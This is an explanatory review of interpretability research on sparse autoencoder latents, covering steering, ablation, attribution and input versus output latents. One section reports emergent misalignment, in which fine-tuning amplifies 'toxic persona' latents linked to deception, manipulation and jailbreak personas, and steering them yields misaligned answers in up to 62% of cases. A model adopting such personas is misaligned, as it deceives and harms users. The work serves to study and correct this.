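Finding a strength that worked was difficult. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a large metal structure. At 11, the same question produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Above about 20, roughly four times the latent's maximum activation, the output was almost always gibberish, although Anthropic had used five and ten times the maximum.

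Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring steering strength in multiples of the latent's maximum activation. In this Llama model, the residual stream's norm roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. Steering at ten times the latent's maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the stream. The best strength was about half the stream's norm, or twice the latent's maximum. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent's maximum was small compared with Claude's residual stream, ten times that maximum could have been a much smaller addition relative to the stream. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this. A larger model may also tolerate more steering, or Anthropic may have picked an unusually good latent.

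The experimenters had another language model score the steered model's replies to 400 instructions on a scale from 0 to 2. They compared the steered model with the unsteered model, given a system prompt to mention the tower in every reply.

| Measure (0 to 2) | Steered with one latent | Told to mention the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the tower | 1.03 | higher |
| Follows the instruction | 1.35 | higher |
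| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Combined score | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, calculated for each reply and then averaged. A reply that gets 0 on any rating gets 0 overall. This explains why 0.44 is so much lower than the three averages above it. Many replies must have scored 0 on at least one rating. Typical failures were mentioning the tower in broken text and writing a good answer that didn't mention it.

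Clamping the latent, instead of adding a constant multiple of its direction, produced more mentions of the tower without harming the other two measures. Making the sampling less random and penalising repeated tokens improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower latents across four layers was only marginally better than steering one. The eight may be redundant, or the search may have missed good steering strengths because the combined score was very noisy.

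The Llama model sometimes contradicted the steering, with replies like "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." The experimenters suggest that other latents may activate and suppress a concept that is too strong, which could also explain why clamping worked better than adding. They have not tested this, but later layers can in principle cancel an added vector.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

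The Golden Gate Bridge is a convenient test of steering because anyone can recognise it in the output. Later work has steered the character a model adopts when it answers, which is more diffuse. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. A leading explanation is that the model learned latents for villainous or deceitful characters in pre-training and the fine-tuning amplifies them.

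This explanation comes from work such as OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which ranks latents by how well they steer the original model towards misalignment. The top one, latent 10, is called the "toxic persona" latent because of what activates it and what the model writes when it is artificially active. The pre-training documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, it activates most on those that try to change the model's idea of who the assistant is. The researchers concluded that the latent represents a simulated character with a consistent set of traits, rather than any single trait.

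If fine-tuning amplifies the relevant latents, they should be among those whose activity differs most between the original and the fine-tuned model, so researchers can shortlist them without guessing at their meanings. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made this comparison, known as model diffing, in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data increased the activity of latents related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas used to defeat safeguards. It reduced the activity of latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

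A difference in activity is only a correlation, so Vetter and colleagues steered individual latents in both directions. Amplifying a latent in an aligned model produced misaligned answers at rates up to 62%. Steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

These results are stronger than those for Golden Gate Claude in two ways. They are rates over many answers rather than a handful of replies. The second experiment also comes closer to testing whether the latents are necessary, because fine-tuning, not the experimenter, had raised their activity, though it is still not quite ablation. The 62% figure is a maximum, and an average latent from the shortlist may have a much smaller effect.

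Vetter and colleagues then looked for the latents' origins in a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus. The documents they retrieved contain recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the characters were in the model before fine-tuning.

### Steering the assistant in and out of character

A user can change a model's character without fine-tuning by asking it to play a role. Danilov and colleagues studied this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, using a total of 42,500 samples to compare the default assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

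They shortlisted latents by their activity on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and on the pronouns "you" and "I". They discarded latents that were active in too few samples or did not distinguish between the settings. For the tokens between turns, they also discarded latents that stopped responding when the instruction was reworded. Finally, they required steering to have the same effect on at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction.

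Fewer than 1% of the latents active at these positions passed the filtering: 108 of 11,755 at layer 9, 225 of 31,357 at layer 17, and 196 of 26,364 at layer 22. Most of the criteria concern when a latent is active, so a latent with a large effect could easily fail them, and these counts therefore don't estimate how many latents can steer.

Fifteen of the surviving latents bring out the assistant when amplified, and their effects become narrower with depth. One at layer 9 makes a persona describe itself as artificial or as a language model. Some at layer 17 make personas comfort the user or ask whether there are any questions. One at layer 22 makes the model introduce Gemma as a language model developed by Google.

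Steering in both directions revealed an opposition between literary and assistant-like writing that amplification alone would have missed. Danilov and colleagues found 92 latents that make writing more vivid and literary. Suppressing 11 of these made the prose plainer and also made the assistant appear in the text, where either it commented on the story or the characters took on its manner. Suppressing 4 of the 15 assistant latents made the text more literary.

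Measurements along the axis between assistant and persona, with random latents as a control, agree with this. Amplifying any of the 11 latents moved the model's internal state towards the personas, and suppressing it moved the state towards the assistant. The p-values were below one in a million at most later layers, but the effects were not all large. Even at its best layer, the weakest of the 11 exceeded the random latents' average by only one standard deviation. If the random latents follow a normal distribution, about one in six would have an effect at least as large. The evidence for an opposition between assistant and persona is therefore convincing for the strongest latents but much less convincing for the weakest.

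One of the strongest candidates is latent 133 at layer 9. It was active in 4.3% of the assistant samples, but in 45% of the teacher samples, nearly all of the samples for the other personas, and all of the stories. Amplifying it adds literary flourishes and mannerisms. Suppressing it brings back the assistant's usual way of talking, often with an introductory remark before the story.

In the 4.3% of samples where the latent was active, nobody had asked for a role or a story. It activated mostly when the user expressed strong emotion, and was active in 23% of samples in one group of messages about stress. In some of these replies, the assistant used a theatrical tone and wrote stage directions. Steering the latent downwards moved several such replies back towards the assistant's normal behaviour. Unlike in Golden Gate Claude, the steering here acted on a state the model had reached without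 intervention, although the steering was still strong.

A latent's activity and its effect do not always match this well. Another latent at layer 9 is active at the start of every story but not in the other settings, so a label based on its activity would be something like "a story begins here". When Danilov and colleagues amplified it, the model stopped telling a story and instead described how one should be written.

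## How much an ordinary latent affects the output

The steering demonstrations used hand-picked latents and amplified them strongly. To test an ordinary latent, researchers remove whatever activation the text produces in it and measure how much the logits change. The studies closest to this test find effects that are detectable but mostly small. They also find that neither a latent's activity nor its correlation with a behaviour predicts the size of its effect well.

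### Activity and influence in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues removed every active latent, one at a time, on two prompts. One was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". To do this, the model has to connect Bryant with Los Angeles, Los Angeles with California, and California with its capital. They measured each latent's effect as the change in the gap between the logits for "Sacramento" and "Albany", the most likely wrong capital.

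They also estimated each latent's effect on this gap by attribution (activation times gradient).

Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active latents. The five largest ablation effects came from latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would go through. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd.

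In the other prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to predict how he feels. Apart from latents that respond to the start of any text, the most active latent was one for a wish to be alone, and it was also one of the two most influential. But the next most active latents responded just to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone", and they did not include the other influential latent, which was for sadness.

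A latent's effect also depends on the question, even when the prompts are about the same person. When Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other wrong answers, the method sometimes picked out latents for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, the influential latents mostly reflected the words of the input or the upcoming output, perhaps because the interesting computation happened before or after the middle layer. A ranking also doesn't show how large the effects are, since some latent has to come first even if none matters much.

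### Sparse effects and small effects

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural SAE latent should affect only a few of its predictions. They removed latents one by one at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every token's logit over 16 positions, none earlier than the ablated one. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

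This gives a vector $v$ with one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at each of the $T = 16$ positions. Their measure of sparsity is

$$S(v) = \frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\sum_j |v_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}\right)^2$$

If removing a latent changes $m$ entries by the same amount $c$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the fraction in brackets is $mc / (\sqrt{m}\,c) = \sqrt{m}$, and its square is $m$. So $S$ is the effective share of predictions that the latent affects. For a vector of random, normally distributed numbers, $S$ is $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

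The SAEs' latents scored between 10% and 14%, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%, hardly better than random. Latents generally had sparser effects in SAEs with more latents, and also in SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once. The second trend reversed at 512 active latents, which is close to the stream's 768 dimensions. At that point reconstruction is easy, so training does little to favor meaningful directions.

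GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a score of 10% is equivalent to changing about 5,000 tokens' logits by equal amounts at every position. This effect is sparser than a random vector's but much broader than promoting a single word.

The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Dividing every entry of $v$ by a thousand leaves $S$ unchanged, so a latent that adds 5 to the logit for "bridge" can get the same score as one that adds 0.005. The improvement with SAE size therefore doesn't show that latents in larger SAEs affect the output more. If a larger SAE splits one broad concept into several narrow ones, each new latent's effect could easily be both sparser and smaller.

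### Removing latents for single words

To measure the size of a latent's effect, a researcher needs to know which logit to watch. This is easy for a latent that responds to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six models for ones like this. The SAEs came from three families: Gemma Scope, which they group with an older GPT-2 collection; LlamaScope; and BatchTopK SAEs trained by the open-source community.

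For the ablations, they chose latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. Wherever such a latent was active in a sample of web text, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and recorded the change in its token's logit. They did the same with random latents of similar activation for comparison.

They repeated the test at 208 layers, counting a layer twice if two SAE families covered it. In 178 of them, removing the single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than removing the random ones did. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in one small model, Gemma-3-1B.

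Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. The table shows the average effects for the five most common kinds of token among the 26,594 latents that Cho and colleagues sorted by type.

| Kind of token | Latents | Average change in logit | Share that moved it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
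| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.063 lowers a token's odds by about 6%. Content nouns make up more than half of the sample, and removing a noun's latent usually moved the logit by less than 0.1. The model would nearly always write the same text without the latent.

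In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the same matrix turns tokens into embeddings and the final stream into logits. Choosing latents that point towards a token's embedding therefore favours latents that directly raise that token's logit, which makes a fall likely from the start. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of the test against control latents with similar alignment, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

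The other points in the opposite direction, because a small effect on a latent's own word may hide a larger effect on other words. A latent for "river" is typically active when the model has just read "river", but the logits at that position are for the next token, so the test measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "river" twice in a row. The latent may mainly help predict "bank" or "flows", just as amplifying the "primary" latent mostly produced "school".

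### Early and late layers

The effect on the token's logit grew steeply with depth. For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. For the BatchTopK SAEs on the same model, it went from −0.006 to −0.182.

Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens at every layer after an ablation to measure how much it disturbed the model's intermediate states. By this measure, ablations in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as those in late layers. They conclude that late latents shape the output directly, while early latents affect it mainly through the processing in later layers.

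This fits the structure of the residual stream, because an early latent has many more layers after it that can turn its vector into something other than a preference for the same token.

The comparison of total disruption is less informative than it looks, though. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter is followed by about 22 layers on average, and one in the last quarter by about three. If the total is a sum over later layers, this alone would make early ablations look seven or eight times as disruptive as late ones. The Gemma Scope figures for Gemma-2-2B differ by a factor of about seven. Only the BatchTopK figures for that model, which differ by a factor of 16, show a clearly larger gap than the number of layers would produce.

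### Why correlations predict effects badly

Cho and colleagues knew which output to watch because each latent had its own word. Researchers usually start with a behaviour instead and look for latents whose activations correlate with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether scores based on this correlation predict the effect of changing the latent.

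Guo and colleagues used four models and eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. A latent's score is the component of the stream along its decoder direction. For each task, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on each latent's score and picked the ten latents with the largest coefficients. Each coefficient predicts how much the log-probability will change if the score rises by one unit. They then steered each latent up and down by a quarter of its score's normal spread and measured the actual change in log-probability per unit of score.

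In the median case, the coefficient was about 130 times the measured effect in GPT-2, 270 times in Gemma-2-2B, 300 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 400 times in Gemma-2-9B. These ratios measure how much the regression overestimates the effects, not the absolute size of the effects. But a researcher who relied on the coefficients would expect far stronger steering than the latents could produce.

Ablation gave similar results, with latents chosen by a more elaborate importance score that allows for dependence between latents. Predictions from gradients had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from regression. The regression figures are low partly because of the scoring. The regression used only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for a latent that was never active there, and Guo and colleagues counted that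 as a wrong sign. In three of the four models, about a third of the latents had a non-negligible attribution but a regression prediction of nearly zero.

Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of how a regression can go wrong. Suppose the model's state has two coordinates that are always equal, $h = (X, X)$, and the output is the second coordinate. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1 because the two always move together, but changing only the first coordinate doesn't affect the output. The gradient with respect to the first coordinate is correctly 0.

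Correlated latents produce the same error in a real model, because a regression attributes to a latent the effects of everything that tends to vary with it, while an intervention changes only that latent. A regression also fits one slope across prompts that may be far apart, although the model's response near any one of them can be quite different. For ablation, a further error arises because the size of the change varies between prompts, and the model may be more or less sensitive where the latent is most active. Gradient attribution avoids these errors for small changes because it measures the slope along the latent's direction, on each prompt separately, and through all the later layers.

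More observations of the same kind would not necessarily help. If natural prompts never move the state along some direction, no statistic based on those prompts can determine how the model would respond to a push in that direction. Guo and colleagues compared each prompt only with others that had the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven. The differences within a group span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions.

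Gradient attribution becomes less accurate when the change to a latent is large. It closely matches the effect of tiny changes, as expected, since that is what a derivative measures. When Guo and colleagues scaled the push to the latent's maximum activation, attribution still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half for most of them. Golden Gate Claude's latent was clamped at ten times its maximum, so gradients would probably have estimated the clamp's effect poorly.

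Attribution is much better for choosing latents within the range where it works. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method gave its top rank to the latent that steered most strongly at one maximum activation. Attribution did so in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the importance score in 3 and the regression coefficient in 1. On new prompts, ablating sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation or regression coefficient, for every model and task. The effects were also larger than those for sets chosen by the importance score in three of the four models, but smaller in Gemma-2-2B.

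### Latents that are never active for their concept

An ablation can also have no effect because the latent is inactive. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such latents in a toy network whose true features are known. The network has to store 32 features in eight dimensions but learns to keep only 22.

Bal trained SAEs on the network's eight-dimensional state and matched each of the 22 features with the latent whose decoder direction was closest to parallel with it, whether it pointed the same way or the opposite way. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times and called the matched latent causally inert if it was never active.

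An SAE with four active latents per input recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were inert for their features despite cosines above 0.999. This happened because the network stores some features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE gives each pair a single latent. That latent can only be active on the positive side, so it responds to only one of the two features even though its direction fits both.

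Ablating the latent therefore does nothing to the other feature, but pushing the latent to a negative value makes that feature appear. In five pairs of this kind, the push moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average, while ablation had exactly zero effect. A researcher who relied on ablation would have discarded a latent that steers very precisely.

The results for a worse SAE, with 13 active latents per input, are less reliable. In Bal's first run, 17 of the SAE's 22 matched latents were inert. The abstract describes these as 77% of the features that passed the test for recovery, but only one of the 17 had passed it. When Bal retrained the SAE with stricter control over the computation, 18 features passed and three of their latents were inert. In the original experiments, this type of SAE had recovered only about 11% of the features, so its behaviour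 evidently varies widely between training runs.

Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inert. This shows that the problem can occur in a real language model, but seven latents are far too few to estimate how often.

### Four explanations for weak effects

Cho and colleagues removed latents only where they were active, so inactive latents cannot explain their results. Removing an active latent might have so little effect for at least four reasons. These reasons are compatible, but each leads to a different prediction.

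| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The concept is spread over several latents | Just after the ablation, the same layer still encodes the concept |
| Later layers repair the change | The concept is gone at the ablated layer but comes back further on |
| The output barely responds to small changes | Beyond a certain size, the effect grows much faster than the change |
| Training rewarded reconstruction, not influence | SAEs trained on downstream effects have more influential latents |

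If removing several latents together has a disproportionately large effect, the cause could be redundancy or a region of low sensitivity, because a joint ablation is a larger change and may push the stream out of that region. Looking at the ablated layer itself is more useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

**Redundancy.** After ablating each latent, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked how highly it ranked the latent's token. With LlamaScope SAEs, the rank stayed within twice its previous value for 96% to 98% of latents. They call this "recovery", but no later layer had run, so nothing could yet have repaired the damage. The rest of the stream must already have pointed towards the token. The test does not show whether that information was in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

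Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs showed less redundancy than LlamaScope, with rates of 62% to 71% on the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each family was trained. However, their main results include LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size and shape, and the other two families only on other models, so the difference could come from the language models instead of the SAEs.

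A latent can have an effect even when the rank stays stable. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-token latent lowered its token's final logit in 88% of cases and moved it by more than 0.1 in 70%. That share is higher than for any kind of word in the pooled results, which is odd if redundancy is the main reason effects are weak. The difference may only reflect different logit scales across models. Still, redundancy in this model clearly reduced the damage from removing the latent but did not prevent it.

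Later layers could repair an ablation by computing the missing concept again from other tokens, or by counteracting it less. To test this, a researcher can run the ablation twice. The first run holds the output of every later layer at its original value, so that only the direct effect of the missing vector reaches the logits. The second lets the later layers respond. If the effect is smaller in the second run, the later layers have repaired part of the change.

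Cho and colleagues found that early ablations disturb many later layers but hardly change the final logit. Later layers may be repairing the damage, but the study can't confirm this because it measured the total effect, which combines the direct route with everything the later layers do. A simpler explanation is that a vector from an early layer may make up only a small part of what reaches the unembedding, because the stream often grows longer as layers add to it and the final normalisation divides by its length.

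An **activation plateau** is a region around the model's activations where the output is almost flat, with steep changes only further out. If the model's usual state lies on one, a latent's gradient is close to zero, and so is the effect of any change that stays inside the plateau. A push large enough to leave the plateau would have an effect out of proportion to its size.

Some steering results seem to show a plateau. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect on the response to a request for business ideas, while 11 clearly brought in the tower. But text can change abruptly even when logits change smoothly, because a token's logit may rise for a long time before it exceeds those of other tokens. Showing a plateau requires measuring logits at a series of strengths.

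The accuracy of attribution is better evidence. If ablation regularly moved the residual stream off a plateau, gradients at the starting point would badly underestimate its effects. But attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet, and it predicted the sign of most ablations in Guo and colleagues' four models. Narrow plateaus are therefore an unlikely general explanation. A plateau wider than the typical ablation would fit the same results, because the response would be flat throughout the ablation. The failure of attribution at five times the maximum doesn't show whether there is a plateau, because the real effect could have been larger than predicted, as a plateau implies, or smaller.

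**The training objective.** An SAE learns to make the squared length of its error small, whatever the error's direction. The model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small change $\delta$ in the stream, the shift in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on all the later layers. Removing latent $i$ means $\delta = -a_i d_i$, so its effect is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} a_i^2\, d_i^{\top} F d_i$. Its value for reconstruction is roughly $a_i^2 \lVert d_i \rVert^2$, which does not involve $F$ at all. Two latents can therefore be equally useful to the SAE while one has a hundred times the effect of the other.

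Two results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful SAE. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even a very large SAE leaves out much that the model uses. In Bal's original experiments, the SAEs with 13 active latents had about a thirtieth of the reconstruction error of those with four, but they recovered 11% of the true features, while those with four recovered all of them. An SAE with more active latents than the state has dimensions can reconstruct the state well from almost any set of directions.

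Neither result directly shows that the training objective is why ordinary latents have weak effects. The direct test is to train SAEs on downstream effects and compare their latents with ordinary ones.

Redundancy has the most direct support so far, but only from latents for single words. Even if the other explanations matter more, a weak effect from one latent does not show that the model doesn't use the concept. The model may have another copy of the concept, or may use it for an output that nobody measured. For example, the Los Angeles latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had little influence on the model's answer when the question was about the Lakers' rival, but was one of the five most influential latents when the question was about the state capital.

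## Latents that detect input and latents that promote output

A researcher who removes a latent can miss its effect by measuring the wrong output, and a label based on the text that activates the latent is little help in choosing the right one. A more direct approach is to find which tokens the latent makes more likely. Arad and colleagues use this approach to distinguish two roles, and a latent can have both or neither. An input-side latent's activation tracks a pattern in the text the model is reading. An output-side latent, when amplified, raises the probability of an identifiable set of tokens.

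### Describing a latent by its effects

Researchers had already drawn this distinction for neurons. An MLP neuron's input weights determine when it activates, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons' output weights with each token's unembedding vector. In the later layers, they found many neurons whose output weights single out a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Prediction neurons raise the logits of these tokens, while suppression neurons, which typically appear in even later layers, lower them. One suppression neuron makes the model less likely to write whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

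That comparison uses only the weights, so, like the logit lens, it covers only the direct route to the output. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) intervened on latents instead in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They define an "output feature" as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. Their example is a latent at layer 32 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, because they share only a high chance that a word about reputation comes next. A label drawn from those passages scored only 0.6 when a language model used it to tell activating passages from others. Random labels score about 0.5, and the median label for latents in the same set of SAEs about 0.74.

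Paulo and colleagues point out that explaining a latent that promotes output from its inputs would mean approximating whatever the model does to predict the next word. This gets harder as models improve, while the latent's effect on the output may remain simple.

Their method, intervention scoring, starts by cutting off each prompt at the first token that activates the latent. They amplify the latent from that token onwards. A small language model looks at the tokens whose probabilities rose most on ten prompts and writes a short description $z$, such as "numbers". On thirty other prompts, they generate up to eight tokens with the intervention ($i$) and without it ($g$). A language model then estimates how likely the description is, given each text. The score is the average difference:

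$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

For example, a score of 3 means the steered text makes the description about 20 times as likely on geometric average, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

A strong enough intervention makes the model write the same thing after every prompt, and that effect is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. For each latent, they search for the intervention strength that produces a set divergence. This avoids the mismatched units of most steering factors because it equalises the change in the output.

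At layer 32, latents had more describable effects than those of a randomly initialised SAE. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with scores for labels drawn from activating text, so some latents that seem uninterpretable from their inputs have clear effects. The correlation is too weak to suggest that detecting input and promoting output exclude each other. In early layers, hardly any latents had describable effects.

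Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to write such descriptions on a large scale with little compute. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the latent's direction and gives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model, which writes the description. TokenChange runs the model being studied on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, clamps the latent to a high value, and averages the change in every token's logit over all passages and positions. The description-writing model is then given the tokens whose logits changed most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but TokenChange includes the effects of later layers.

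In the input test, a language model used the latent's description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average. In the output test, the model containing the latent generated twelve short texts while the latent was amplified, and did the same for each of two random latents. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

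Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by large margins. For Gemma 2, combining all three kinds of evidence did better than any one of them by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

Considering a latent's activating inputs together with its effect on the output can also reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. For example, one latent is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, which suggests a latent for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

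Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared activation-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope latents to see how often the two disagree.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The analysis included only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test. This probably favours latents whose inputs and outputs are alike, so the two may differ more often among latents in general.

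Descriptions of a latent's effect on output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 latents in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia lists as dead, using the tokens and descriptions that their two methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the start-of-text marker and a single token, so latents that need such prompts may still be inactive in ordinary text.

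### The input score and the output score

A written description of a latent is useful to people but hard to rank, and a language model may word it badly. Arad and colleagues replace the description with a list $\ell$ of the latent's top 20 tokens under the logit lens, and measure how well the list matches the latent's inputs and effects.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and record the most active token in each. Calling these tokens $T$, the score is the share of them that are on the list:

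$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent with a steering factor of 10. Among the 20 tokens on the list, they find the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions, $\ell^*$. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

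$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Their example is a latent for "apple". Suppose its list contains various spellings of "apple" and "apples", and that 40 sentences strongly activate the latent (the numbers here are invented). In 34 of them, the latent is most active on one of those spellings. In the other six, it is most active on "pie" or "cider", which are not on the list. The input score is then $34/40 = 0.85$.

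Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and, before steering, the best token on the list ranks 4,000th with a probability of 0.00002. Then $P_{\text{unsteered}} = (1 - 4{,}000/256{,}000) \times 0.00002$, or about 0.00002. After steering, "apple" ranks first with a probability of 0.6, so $P_{\text{steered}}$ is almost exactly 0.6, and the output score is also about 0.6. Because the unsteered term hardly matters after a neutral prompt, Arad and colleagues can leave it out and run only one forward pass for each latent.

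The rank also has little effect on the score. Probabilities sum to one, so a token with a probability of at least 0.01 must rank in the top 100, and with a vocabulary of this size the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely token on the list.

### Why "primary" produces "school"

The latent for "primary" at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top five logit-lens tokens are all forms of "hair". When Arad and colleagues amplified it by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Amplifying it too much made the model repeat "hair".

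An input score of 0 means that the latent never activated most strongly on any form of "hair". It is presumably active just before the word, on text that makes "hair" likely to come next.

The two latents behave differently because the residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and must encode a prediction of the next token by the last layer. Later layers use the "primary" latent as information about the current word, so the model predicts a common continuation, "school". By layer 22, the model has computed more of its next-token prediction, and the "hair" latent contributes directly to it.

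The logit lens cannot distinguish latents that detect a word from latents that promote it in Gemma 2, because these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A direction that represents "primary" as the current word therefore looks like one that promotes "primary" as the next word.

### Input-side latents come early, output-side latents late

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 latents respectively. In the first half of the layers, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Latents in the layers in between score low on both.

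This agrees with the evidence from prediction neurons and with two other findings. Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores are higher in later layers, and Cho and colleagues found that removing a latent for a single word lowers that word's logit more in late layers.

The shared matrix probably contributes to the high input scores in early layers. An early-layer latent that detects a token is likely to have a direction close to that token's embedding, so the logit lens returns the same token. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the logit lens might return something unrelated, and the latent would get a low input score even if it detected its token reliably. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models, so their survey can't show how much of the early pattern depends on the shared matrix.

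Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 excludes about 60% of the latents. In effect, one of the 20 tokens must reach a probability of 1%. Scores in the first half of the model are mostly near zero, so this threshold must partly select for later layers. Even so, filtering this way improves the results of steering with SAEs on AxBench.

### Hybrid latents

Only a few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. The table compares five such latents from Gemma-2-2B with the latents for "primary" and "hair".

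| Top logit-lens token | Layer | Input score | Output score | Word that steering produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | school |
| hair | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | hair |
| have | 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 | been |
| entered | 13 | 0.78 | 0.39 | into |
| long | 17 | 0.87 | 0.35 | term |
| contact | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | lenses |
| missions | 20 | 0.87 | 0.30 | statement |

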